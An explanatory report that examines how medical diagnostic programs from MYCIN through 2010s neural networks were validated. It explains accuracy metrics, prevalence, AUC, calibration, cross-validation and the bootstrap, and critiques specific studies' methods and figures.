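# Were medical AI diagnostic studies of the 2000s and 2010s validated well enough for clinical use?

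## Diagnostic programs and how their accuracy is measured

A diagnostic program is software that takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results or a scan, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Ledley and Lusted proposed mathematical models of diagnostic reasoning in 1959. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating bacterial infections. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (Alder, Michel and colleagues, 2014) describes MYCIN as probably the best-known expert system in medicine.

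Between 2000 and 2019, researchers published thousands of papers reporting that several kinds of programs could diagnose disease with high accuracy. Whether those accuracy figures justified using the programs on patients depends on what the developers counted as a correct diagnosis and which patients they tested the programs on.

Diagnostic studies, which measure how well a program tells whether a patient has a given disease now, bear most directly on this report's question. Prognostic studies, which predict a later outcome such as recurrence or death, use much the same methods, and reviewers often mix the two. *How artificial intelligence tools can be used to assess individual patient risk*, for instance, lists a network for detecting heart attacks in the same table as one for predicting what happens after a heart attack.

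### The programs

An expert system draws conclusions from rules or weighted facts that specialists supply, often in the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". In 2001, Garcia, Cooke and colleagues tested one such system, PERFEX, in *Diagnostic Performance of an Expert System for the Interpretation of Myocardial Perfusion*. PERFEX interprets heart scans that show how well blood reaches each part of the heart muscle, at rest and under stress. It first compares each region of the scan with normal limits for the patient's sex. It then uses 32 descriptors to locate the weak regions and gives each one a certainty factor from −1 (definitely no disease) to +1 (definitely disease). Experts had drawn up 253 if/then rules from the scans of 461 other patients, and the program uses these rules to combine the numbers into a certainty of disease for each coronary artery. A result of 0.2 or more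 counts as disease. The whole process takes less than three seconds.

Other expert systems were far broader. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* reports that DiagnosisPro covered 11,000 diseases and 30,000 findings.

With a neural network, as Wallis (2001) noted in an editorial on PERFEX, the programmer writes no explicit rules. The simplest network multiplies each input $x_i$ (the patient's age, say, or an enzyme level) by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

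$$y = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)\right)}$$

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known diagnoses of a set of example patients as closely as possible. Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, point out that this network, with a suitable measure of error, is the same as logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Most medical networks of the time added a "hidden" layer of such units between the inputs and the output, which allows more complicated boundaries between the sick and the healthy. This flexibility also means that a network can fit chance patterns in its training cases, which is called overfitting, so a good score on those cases is very little evidence that it will be accurate on new patients.

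In *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002) used a network of this sort on 2,204 adults who came to an emergency department with chest pain. It took 40 variables from the history, the examination, the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and blood markers, all available when a doctor first assessed the patient. The network identified 121 of the 128 patients with heart attacks and correctly ruled out a heart attack in 95.9% of the others, even though 5% of the inputs were missing on average. Such networks were small by later standards. The program in *An artificial neural network to safely reduce the number of ambulance ECGs*, for example, averaged the outputs of 25 networks, each with one hidden layer of 15 units.

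Computer-aided detection means using software to find signs of disease in images. Neural networks were used for this early on, and Dybowski and Gant's book includes a chapter on one such system, PAPNET, which screened cervical smears. But many image programs relied on features that experts had specified by hand. For example, a programmer would write code to find the small haemorrhages of diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases* gives results for two retinopathy programs of this period. One from 2008 flagged 84% of the cases that needed referral and cleared 64% of the rest. In 2013, the Iowa Detection Program flagged 96.8% and cleared 59.4%, so it missed about 3 in 100 diseased cases and raised a false alarm on about 41 in 100 of the others.

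Deep networks, which have many layers and work directly on the pixels, displaced much of this hand-built machinery from about 2016. The best-known early example also concerns retinopathy. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues collected 128,175 retinal photographs, and a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each one three to seven times. Their network had 22 million adjustable parameters and no built-in description of what a haemorrhage looks like. For each photograph, the training procedure compared the network's output with the panel's grade and changed the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It went through the whole collection many times.

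### From patient records to a headline figure

Despite these differences, the papers follow a common plan. The developers gather records of past patients, choose which facts to use as inputs, and label each patient with a diagnosis from a reference standard. This is the method they treat as giving the true answer, such as biopsy, follow-up or a panel of specialists. They write the rules or train the network on some of the patients, then run the program on others or use cross-validation, which rotates the same patients through training and testing. Finally, they count how often the program agrees with the reference standard.

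*Context-sensitive autoassociative memories as expert systems in medical diagnosis* (Pomi and Olivera, 2006) describes building and testing a program to recognise late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in newborn babies. The program is a neural network, which some authors also called an "expert system", stretching the term. The training data came from a published study of 47 babies with suspected sepsis in one intensive care unit. Blood culture was the reference standard, and 16 of the babies tested positive. Pomi and Olivera set the network's weights using the study's summary statistics for signs such as metabolic acidosis and a low platelet count. They then tested the program on 15 more babies from the same unit, whom one of them had observed.

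| | Baby had sepsis | Baby did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Program's answer: sepsis | 10 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) |
| Program's answer: no sepsis | 0 (false negatives) | 4 (true negatives) |

Almost every figure in this literature comes from a table like this one. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the program flags, here 10 of 10, or 100%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 14 of 15, or 93.3%. Pomi and Olivera report this accuracy in their abstract.

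The specificity is based on only five babies without sepsis, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 5 runs from about 28% to above 99%. A program that called every baby septic would have been 67% accurate on this test.

### What counts as the right answer

The reference standard determines the columns of the table, so a different standard can change the results considerably. Garcia and colleagues tested PERFEX against two standards in the same 655 patients. Measured against physicians' readings of the scans, the program had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 73%. Measured against coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the arteries), it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of only 42%.

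Both standards are defensible. Agreement with physicians shows that the rules capture what physicians do, which is the purpose of an expert system, while angiography measures the disease more directly. The physicians themselves had a specificity of just 21% against angiography. Garcia and colleagues attribute such low values partly to how doctors select patients for the test.

Developers in the same specialty often chose different standards for the correct diagnosis. Alder and colleagues reviewed 25 rheumatology systems, whose reference diagnoses came from published criteria, a consensus of specialists, the discharge record or a single rheumatologist. The share of cases that the systems got right ranged from 43.1% to 99.9%, but because the standards differed, it is hard to tell how much of that range reflects differences between the programs.

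### Predictive values and prevalence

A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know something that sensitivity and specificity do not supply, namely how likely it is that this patient has the disease. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. For the sepsis program they are 10 of 11 (91%) and 4 of 4 (100%). Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of the tested patients who have the disease. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula:

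$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. If half of 10,000 patients have the disease, the program flags 4,500 of the 5,000 who are ill and 500 of the 5,000 who are not, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If 1% of 10,000 people have the disease, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not, so only 90 of its 1,080 positive results, or about 8%, are correct.

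Accuracy is 90% in both populations. The physician Eisenberg pointed out that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy is the same at any prevalence, so it does not reflect the fact that eleven out of twelve positive results in the second population are false. A program that cleared everyone in that population would be 99% accurate. Negative results become more reliable as the disease becomes rarer. In the second population, 8,910 of the 8,920 people whom the program clears are healthy.

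Prevalence has a large effect on positive predictive value in real data too. In one study of a liver scan, three-quarters of the patients had an abnormality and 88% of positive results were right. Altman and Bland calculated that this would fall to 45% if only a quarter of patients had an abnormality. In the sepsis test, 10 of the 15 babies (67%) were septic, compared with 34% of the group that supplied the training data. At 34%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the program's positive predictive value drops from 91% to about 72%. For the chest-pain network, if its percentages apply to all 2,204 patients, there were about 85 false alarms and 121 correct ones, so roughly 59% of alarms were right. That may still be quite useful in an emergency department, but a reader who saw only "95.9% specificity" might expect a much higher share.

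### Thresholds, AUC and calibration

Most programs produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as disease. A lower threshold detects more people who have the disease but also flags more people who don't. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for their retinopathy network at two thresholds, using the majority decision of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the reference standard. On their larger test set, the higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%, and the lower one gave 97.5% and 93.4%.

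The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes a program's accuracy across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The retinopathy network had an AUC of 0.991.

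The AUC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one diseased case with one healthy case at a time. The development set included extra abnormal images, and 28.1% of its images showed disease that called for referral, compared with 7.8% in the larger test set. By the formula above, about 85% of the positive results at the looser threshold would be correct at a prevalence of 28.1% and about 55% at 7.8%, though the AUC could be 0.991 in both cases.

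The AUC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. *Prognostic models* (Wyatt and Altman, 1995) gives an example: if a model predicts a 40% risk of death for a group of patients, 40% of them should die. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a doctor who treats everyone above a 20% risk would treat a different set of patients.

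### From a published figure to use on patients

*Validity of prediction models* lists whether a model improves decisions as a further property, alongside calibration and the ability to tell patients apart. A two-by-two table cannot show whether a model improves decisions. The conclusion that doctors should use a program follows from its published accuracy only if one accepts five premises.

1. The way the developers used their data did not inflate the figure. Garcia and colleagues, for example, chose PERFEX's cut-off by looking for the best agreement with physicians among the same 655 patients on whom they then reported its performance.
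2. The test patients and their diagnoses resemble those of the clinic where doctors would use the program.
3. The accuracy holds in other hospitals. The direct check is external validation, which tests the finished, unchanged program on patients from another place, period or setting.
4. The paper reports enough for a reader to check all this. The abstract of the PERFEX paper describes the 175 people without coronary disease as healthy volunteers, and it takes the methods section to show that they were patients whom doctors had referred for a heart scan.
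5. Using the program improves care, either through better decisions or through better health, compared with care without it. Gulshan and colleagues left this open for their own network and called for research on it.

Wyatt and Altman had made the argument earlier about prognostic models. They wrote that doctors should want a model to be credible, accurate, general and clinically effective before relying on it, and compared a model without a clinical trial to a drug tested only in the laboratory. *Prognosis and prognostic research* likewise treats validation as only part of the evidence that practitioners need, and extends the point to diagnostic models.

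The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, an accuracy figure that is honestly measured, well reported and true in every hospital still doesn't help a patient whose doctor would have made the same diagnosis without the program. Each premise is an empirical claim about what the studies of 2000 to 2019 did, so each needs its own test.

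## What validation meant for expert systems

Developers of rule-based programs had their own tradition of testing, which is older than most of the studies in question and in one respect more demanding. A program built on a specialist's rules can fail in several ways. The programmers may have entered the rules incorrectly, the rules themselves may be wrong, doctors may find the program too slow to use, or they may not believe it. By the early 1990s, computer scientists had separate names for the tests that would catch each of these problems.

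Salem, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of the applications of Expert Systems*, used four such tests to grade programs in urology, which covers the urinary tract and male reproductive organs. They took the tests from a 1989 paper by Benbasat and Dhaliwal and from O'Keefe and O'Leary's 1993 survey, *Expert system verification and validation*.

| Test | Question | Typical check |
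|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the developers build the system right? | Search the rules for contradictions, loops and dead ends |
| Validation | Did they build the right system, one that gives right answers? | Run it on cases and compare its answers with a standard |
| Evaluation | Is it usable and useful? | Have the intended users work with it |
| Credibility | Do users trust it? | Ask them |

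Verification doesn't require patients, because software can check the rules for circular reasoning and for pairs that share the same conditions but reach opposite conclusions. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that such an anomaly may be deliberate, and that a real error may not produce one. For example, if a specialist is wrong about a disease and the programmer copies the mistake faithfully, verification won't detect it.

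O'Keefe and O'Leary list five levels because they separate usability (which they call assessment) from worth to the organisation (evaluation). Each level depends on the ones below it. They also warn that a poorly validated program that gives wrong advice may still seem credible if it responds quickly and has an attractive interface.

PERFEX, the rule-based program for heart scans, can illustrate how a program might pass some of these evaluations and fail others. Suppose a search of its rules found no contradictions, so it passed verification. Whether it passes validation depends on what the hospital wants from it. It agreed fairly well with physicians' readings, but judged by angiography, it would flag more than half of patients with clear arteries. It would therefore fail validation at a hospital that hoped to spare those patients an angiogram. It is fast enough to satisfy anyone, but it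 could still fail on usefulness if a cardiologist has to read every scan anyway and never changes a decision because of the program. Doctors might well trust it regardless, since it mostly agrees with them.

### MYCIN and the blinded comparison

The best-known attempt to validate a medical expert system predates this vocabulary. MYCIN's developers ran three studies in the 1970s, and their chapter *The Problem of Evaluation* describes what went wrong with the first two. In the first, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75% of it. Critics objected that the judges came from the same hospital as the program, so the second study used ten specialists, half of them from other centres. Approval was again about 75%, and some judges took more than a year to return their forms.

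The developers found this figure discouraging because they had wanted approval in at least 90% of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients. But they did not know what score a human specialist would get from the same judges. The judges also knew they were grading a computer, and some of their comments were about computers in general, for example that a machine could not sense how sick a patient was.

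*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every case from a written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one of the ten prescribers was a program.

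The judges rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. A majority of the judges accepted MYCIN's choice in seven of ten cases. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while the student did so three times and two faculty members did so once each.

This is a good design, and many later studies did not match it, but the study showed less than its reputation suggests. On ten cases, MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best-rated faculty member received 50. The study also tested the choice of drugs before anyone had identified the organism, so it gives no sensitivity or specificity for a diagnosis.

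MYCIN's developers used expert opinion as the standard because a patient may die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one, and the laboratory may eventually grow a rare organism that no sensible doctor would have suspected. They therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even where both turned out to be wrong. But the experts often disagreed with each other. In a later analysis of the same data, two judges picked at random disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten, and for 53 of the 100 prescriptions there was no two-thirds majority either way. With this much disagreement among the judges, 75% approval may have been close to the best that anyone could achieve, and the original target of 90% was probably unrealistic.

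Yu and colleagues did not determine whether practising doctors would accept the program or whether it would help patients. The chapter on the three studies lists nine steps from first design to general release. The fourth is a structured test of performance, and the fifth is a test of whether users find the system acceptable. According to the chapter, only a few expert systems had reached the fourth step, and essentially none had been formally assessed at the fifth.

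### General diagnostic programs and written cases

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine. By the 1990s companies were selling programs that took a patient's findings and returned a ranked list of possible diseases from all of internal medicine. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested four of these programs: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 summaries of difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the findings into each program using the vocabulary its developer provided, then compared the resulting lists with the patients' diagnoses and the experts' own lists.

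The share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diseases on a program's list were relevant to the case, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant and had not thought of. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. The journal's accompanying editorial, Kassirer's *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), gave the programs a C.

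This test and the blinded test of MYCIN both used vignettes, short written descriptions of patients whose diagnoses are already known. With vignettes, every program and doctor gets the same cases, the answers are not in dispute, and testers can include as many cases of a rare disease as they like. Developers can also rerun the whole set after changing a program's rules to check that fixing one error has not caused others.

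The difficulty with vignettes is that someone has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings matter, and put them into medical language, often knowing the answer. A person typing symptoms into a program at home has had no such help. MYCIN's first judges had a related complaint. They could not get a feel for the patients from a typescript, and they wondered how the program could.

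The choice of cases matters just as much. In a companion paper, *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (1993), O'Keefe and O'Leary call figures such as "90% correct" meaningless because they depend entirely on the cases presented. That is a little too strong, since scores on a fixed set of cases do allow a fair comparison between programs, but a score of 52% on 105 hard cases does not predict how often a program would be right in an ordinary clinic. Hard cases may understate its accuracy there, and invented cases may overstate it because, as O'Keefe and O'Leary note, the people who write them are tempted to write to the program's known strengths. If every patient in the set has a disease, the results also give no estimate of how often the program would diagnose disease in a healthy patient.

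A test that counts a success whenever the right disease appears somewhere on a list of suggestions measures whether the program could have reminded a doctor of that disease. Researchers running vignettes cannot establish whether the doctor would have noticed it on the list, ordered the right test and ignored the other suggestions. That requires evaluating the program with its users.

### 168 urology programs

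Salem and colleagues' review gives an idea of how often developers went beyond validation. They searched seven databases for urology programs published between 1960 and 2016, found 1,087 records, and included 168 systems. They used "expert system" broadly, to include neural networks and other learning programs. Many of the systems made prognoses, such as whether a bladder cancer would return after surgery. Once the reviewers had more than a hundred articles, they excluded any that closely resembled those already included, so their counts describe the variety of this literature better than its volume.

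The abstract of Salem and colleagues' paper disagrees with its charts on some counts. The abstract gives 31 neural networks, but the chart of model types shows 126 out of 169 systems (the total is 168 elsewhere in the paper). The chart fits the rest of the paper much better. The abstract also gives 15 prostate cancer systems, while the chart of diseases shows 91. The text reports 15 for just one group, the programs meant to identify useful research variables, so the abstract's figures seem to have come from that group. According to the chart of model types, the other systems were 13 hybrids of neural networks and fuzzy logic (which lets a statement be partly true), 9 rule-based systems, 8 fuzzy rule-based systems and 13 of other kinds.

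Salem and colleagues counted 166 of the 169 systems as validated. The usual test for a program that learned from data was an AUC, calculated on held-out patients or by cross-validation. The reviewers call the methods acceptable overall, but they recorded whether a validation existed and did not apply a formal tool for judging its risk of bias. One of the 166 is a fuzzy-logic program for prostate cancer whose validation method they list as "None". Another, a model that predicts a blood marker after prostate surgery, had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values in three patients.

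A rule-based program for deciding which men need a first prostate biopsy is perhaps more typical of the small studies. On 25 test cases, it had a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 62%. These figures imply that it flagged all 13 men with cancer and eight of the 12 without, so it would have spared four men a biopsy. The program counts as validated in the review, but validation in this sense does not cover questions such as whether sparing four men in 25 a biopsy is worthwhile.

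Smith, Nugent and McClean (2002), in *Implementation of intelligent decision support systems in health care*, searched Medline for one type of "black box" system and concluded that researchers were not adequately addressing how well its outputs performed. They thought this might be one reason health services had not accepted such systems.

Salem and colleagues found that the developers of nine of the urology systems had used human opinion as the gold standard. They object that a biopsy, not a clinician's impression, establishes prostate cancer, and that errors in the standard can invalidate a study. MYCIN's developers had also used expert opinion, but to grade treatment advice, for which no better standard existed. The case for relying on expert opinion is much weaker when a pathologist can confirm the disease under a microscope.

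Evaluation was almost absent. Only six systems had any:

| Year | What the program did | Type | Test with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Held a therapeutic dialogue with couples who had sexual problems | Rule-based | Assessments by 10 patients |
| 1991 | Advised nurses on incontinence in long-term care | Rule-based | Pilot randomised trial in three centres |
| 1995 | Guided behavioural treatment of incontinence in women | Rule-based | Randomised trial with 60 participants |
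| 2004 | Gave patients information on continence | Rule-based | Patients' feedback, with no control group |
| 2007 | Looked for prostate cancer in ultrasound images | Matching to similar past cases | Usability test, with no significant effect |
| 2013 | Helped ward nurses diagnose urinary problems | Rule-based | Usability questionnaire |

The 2004 program had user feedback but no validation, so patients had commented on advice that nobody had checked for accuracy. Five of the six were rule-based and none was a neural network, although the total included 126 neural networks and only about one in twenty systems was rule-based. People who write a program's questions and answers by hand may be more likely to ask users what they think of them.

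Salem and colleagues state that none of the systems had live testing in a well-designed study, but their own tables list two randomised trials. They may have meant that the trials were not good enough, since they describe both as small and one as short. They also write that developers never tested credibility, yet they credit three systems with it, including the two that had trials. These discrepancies do little to strengthen the evidence for later programs. Both trials date from the 1990s and concerned the management of incontinence, and the tables include no randomised trial of a program from 2000 onwards.

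No paper reported verifying its system either, though the reviewers suspect that developers did some verification without publishing it. The omission matters little for most of the sample, because the classic checks look for contradictions between rules, and a neural network has no written rules to search. Its developers had to rely much more on validation, which in most of these papers meant testing the system on patients from the same source as the training cases.

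## Cross-validation and other tests on the developers' own data

Developers with records from only one hospital still need to know how well their program would do on new patients. Internal validation is any method of estimating this from the records they have.

### Overfitting

Overfitting can make a program look perfect when it has learned nothing. For example, the simplest network, with one weight per input, might be trained on 28 patients with 60 measurements each. Even if the measurements are random numbers and the diagnoses are coin tosses, it can get all 28 diagnoses right. When there are more adjustable weights than patients, some combination of weights will almost always fit, much as a straight line can pass through any two points. On new patients, the network would be right half the time. Statisticians use the term "optimism" for the difference between its apparent accuracy of 100%,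 measured on the cases that trained it, and its true accuracy of 50%.

*Applications of Machine Learning in Cancer Prediction and Prognosis* (Cruz and Wishart, 2007) describes a network that predicted the return of throat cancer from the activity of 60 genes. Its developers had 28 cases and claimed an accuracy of 86%. Cruz and Wishart thought it quite likely that the network had overfitted.

Real measurements usually carry some information about the disease, so a program learns a mixture of real patterns and chance ones. The share of chance patterns tends to grow with more weights and shrink with more patients. A network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ units and one output has $h(d+1)+(h+1)$ weights, or 421 for 40 inputs and 10 hidden units. *Artificial neural networks for diagnosis and survival prediction in colon cancer* gives the rule of thumb that overfitting generally occurs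 with fewer than two patients per weight, so this network would need 842 patients. Cruz and Wishart's rule is at least five patients per input, which would make 200 enough.

These rules are very rough. Gulshan and colleagues' retinopathy network had far more parameters than training photographs, yet it did well on separate test images. Counting parameters can warn a developer that a program may overfit, but measuring how much it has overfitted requires testing it on patients whose data were not used to train it.

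### Holding some patients back

The simplest method is the split sample. The developer randomly sets aside perhaps 30% of the patients, trains the program on the rest, and then runs the finished program once on those set aside. The result is a fair estimate of the program's accuracy on new patients from the same source if the patients set aside are a random sample from that source and nothing about them influenced the program.

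Developers can easily break the second condition without noticing. Training a network for too long makes it overfit, so developers often stop when its accuracy on patients outside the training group begins to fall. If they use the test group for this, the test results influence which version of the program they keep. One prognostic study that Cruz and Wishart praise avoided this by dividing 2,441 breast cancer patients into three equal groups for training, monitoring the training, and the final test.

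Few developers had as many as 2,441 patients. *A Survey on Computational Intelligence Approaches for Predictive Modeling in Prostate Cancer* (Cosma, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that its developers trained on 92 men and tested on 29. Its AUC was 0.944, but Cosma and colleagues call the result inconclusive because of the small dataset and the way the developers validated the network. A network that classified 26 of 29 patients correctly would have an accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. Salem and colleagues include in their tables a network that predicted the results of a kidney operation in children and scored 100% on 16 patients, for which the interval extends down to 79%.

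A different shuffle would also have put different patients in the test group, and with so few patients in it, the score could easily change by several points. The test is no longer fair if a developer reshuffles after a disappointing result and reports the better score.

*Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect*, a systematic review, calls the split sample an incorrect way to measure optimism and recommends cross-validation or the bootstrap. The advice is good for a study of 121 men, but the criticism seems too harsh for very large datasets, where holding back a third of the patients does little harm.

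### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, every patient takes a turn in the test group. With 300 patients and ten folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups of 30.
2. Train the program on nine groups (270 patients) and test it on the tenth.
3. Discard that program and train a new one from scratch, leaving out a different group.
4. After ten rounds, count the correct answers over all 300 patients.

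In symbols, if $y_i$ is patient $i$'s true diagnosis and $\hat{y}_i^{(-i)}$ is the answer from the program whose training left out that patient's group, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{CV}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(-i)} = y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Ten-fold cross-validation on 300 patients trains ten programs, each on 270 patients, and tests each on the other 30. Every patient is used for testing, but no program is tested on its own training cases. The developer normally then trains the program that doctors would use on all 300 patients, so cross-validation evaluates the training method rather than that final program. The score tends to be slightly too low for the final program, which is trained on 30 more patients than each of the ten tested.

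The estimate assumes that the patients are independent and that the developer repeats the whole model-building process in each round, including any selection of inputs. Developers often stratify the folds, giving each about the same proportion of diseased patients as the full dataset.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single patient, so 300 patients require 300 rounds of training. Each program trains on 299 patients, so the smaller training set barely lowers the score. The score also doesn't depend on a random division of the patients, which is why Cruz and Wishart recommend the method. However, the score is still uncertain when there are few patients, and the method can give odd results. Suppose 50 patients are ill and 50 are healthy, and a useless program always gives the more common diagnosis among its training cases. Leaving out an ill patient makes "healthy" more common,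 and leaving out a healthy patient makes "ill" more common. The program gets every patient wrong and scores 0%, although it would be right about half the time on new patients.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the optimism directly and subtracts it. From 300 patients, the developer draws 300 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and on average about 37% don't appear at all. A program trained on this sample takes two tests, on the same sample and on the original 300. It usually does better on the sample, and the difference is one estimate of the optimism. The developer repeats this $B$ times, often 200 or more, and corrects the apparent accuracy of the program trained on the real data:

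$$\text{corrected accuracy} = A_{\text{apparent}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(A_b^{\text{sample}} - A_b^{\text{original}}\right)$$

The bootstrap result applies to the final program, trained on all the patients. The method works well for fairly simple models. It assumes that a bootstrap sample differs from the original data in much the same way as the original data differ from the wider group of patients.

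This assumption fails for a program that memorises its cases. In the coin-toss example, a program that memorises every training patient and diagnoses everyone else at random has an apparent accuracy of 100%. Each program trained on a bootstrap sample memorises about 63% of the original patients and is right by chance for half of the other 37%, so it scores about 82% on the original data. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points and the corrected accuracy is 82%, although the true accuracy is 50%. Some variants of the bootstrap address this problem by testing only on the patients left out of each sample. For a flexible neural network, cross-validation is safer than the plain bootstrap.

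### What a careful internal test can establish

Developers have good reason to use these methods. A developer who follows the rules gets a nearly unbiased estimate of accuracy on new patients from the same source, without waiting for another hospital's data. If the estimate is poor, the developer has no reason to spend money on a larger study. Cruz and Wishart write that five or ten folds are enough to validate almost any learning program internally.

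One of Cruz and Wishart's examples, which they class as a study of cancer risk, tried to tell 63 women with breast cancer from 74 women without it, using 98 inherited gene variants. The developers ran 20-fold cross-validation five times, dividing the data differently each time, and chose the two or three most informative variants separately within each fold. They also ran a permutation test, which checks whether the method finds patterns in meaningless data, and the method's accuracy on that data was at most 50%. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, was the most accurate program on the real data, at 69%.

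That result is modest, since calling every woman healthy would have been right 54% of the time, but there is good reason to believe it. Cruz and Wishart add that they had heard of a similar result in another 200 people.

Cosma and colleagues go further and describe cross-validation as a way to estimate how accurate a model will be in clinical practice. It can do this only if the clinic sees the same kind of patients as the study, measures them in the same way and diagnoses them by the same standard. All ten folds come from one set of records, so any peculiarity of those records appears in both the training and test groups.

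### 79% against 81%

In *Early prostate cancer diagnosis by using artificial neural networks* (2009), Çınar, Engin and colleagues sought to support decisions about prostate cancer without a biopsy, using data on 300 men, 100 of whom had cancer. *PROSTAT KANSER RİSKİNİNİN DEĞERLENDİRİLMESİ* ("assessment of prostate cancer risk"), a Turkish conference paper by Çınar, Engin and colleagues on what appears to be the same data, describes the method more fully. The men had come to the urology department of one hospital in İzmir between September 2005 and May 2007, and their diagnoses came from pathology.

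The team started with a dozen measurements and kept four: the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), prostate volume, the ratio of the two, and whether the man smoked. They chose these with statistical tests on all 300 men before any cross-validation, which is a form of leakage. They then compared three ways of training the network, averaging the results of each over ten test sets. The accuracies were 78.9%, 79.1% and 79.3%, so the best and worst differed by about one man in 300.

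Cosma and colleagues give these results for the 2009 paper:

| Program | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81.0% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Support vector machine | 84.2% | 74.8% | 81.1% |

The second row can't be right. With 100 men who had cancer and 200 who did not, a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 74.8% give an accuracy of 77.9%. Swapping the two figures gives 81.1%, so the table probably has them the wrong way round. In that case the support vector machine, despite its higher accuracy, would have missed more cancers than the network, about 25 of the 100 compared with 19.

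Cosma and colleagues write that the support vector machine slightly outperformed the network. Whether 300 patients can support this depends on how precise the two accuracies are. An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ patients is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 79.1% plus or minus 4.6 points for the network (about 74% to 84%) and 81.1% plus or minus 4.4 points for the support vector machine (about 77% to 86%). These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats the 300 answers as independent, but the ten programs that produced them shared most of their training patients.

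Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because both programs were tested on the same men. If they mostly failed on the same difficult cases, even a small difference might be real. The right method is a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the men whom one program got right and the other got wrong. The difference of two points is about six men. If the support vector machine was right about six men whom the network got wrong, and the reverse never happened, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the programs were equally accurate) would be 0.03. If the support vector machine alone was right about 18 men and the network alone was right about 12, the difference would still be six, but the p-value would be 0.36.

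The published percentages rule out the first possibility. If the swap is real, the network correctly identified about six more of the cancers, and the support vector machine correctly cleared about 12 more of the other men. The programs must then have differed on at least 18 men, and the p-value can't be much below 0.2. If the percentages are correct as printed, the support vector machine was less accurate than the network. Either way, the study gives no good reason to prefer one program to the other.

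Hand (2006) made the general point in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that the apparent superiority of more sophisticated methods may be something of an illusion, because comparisons often ignore important aspects of real problems.

In the conference paper, Çınar and colleagues concluded that their network could assist specialists. They built an interface that assigned each man to a "risk-free zone" or a "risky zone", and suggested that family doctors use such a system to decide where to send patients. Given the network's sensitivity and specificity, it would assign about 175 of the 300 men to the risk-free zone, and 19 of those men, or 11%, would have cancer.

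Cross-validation reveals little about how a network will perform in other places, as the smoking data show. In this hospital, 69% of the men with cancer smoked, compared with 29% of the others. If that gap came from the way the hospital attracted patients or recorded their habits, the network would have learned a pattern that is useless elsewhere, yet using it would have improved its scores on all ten test sets.

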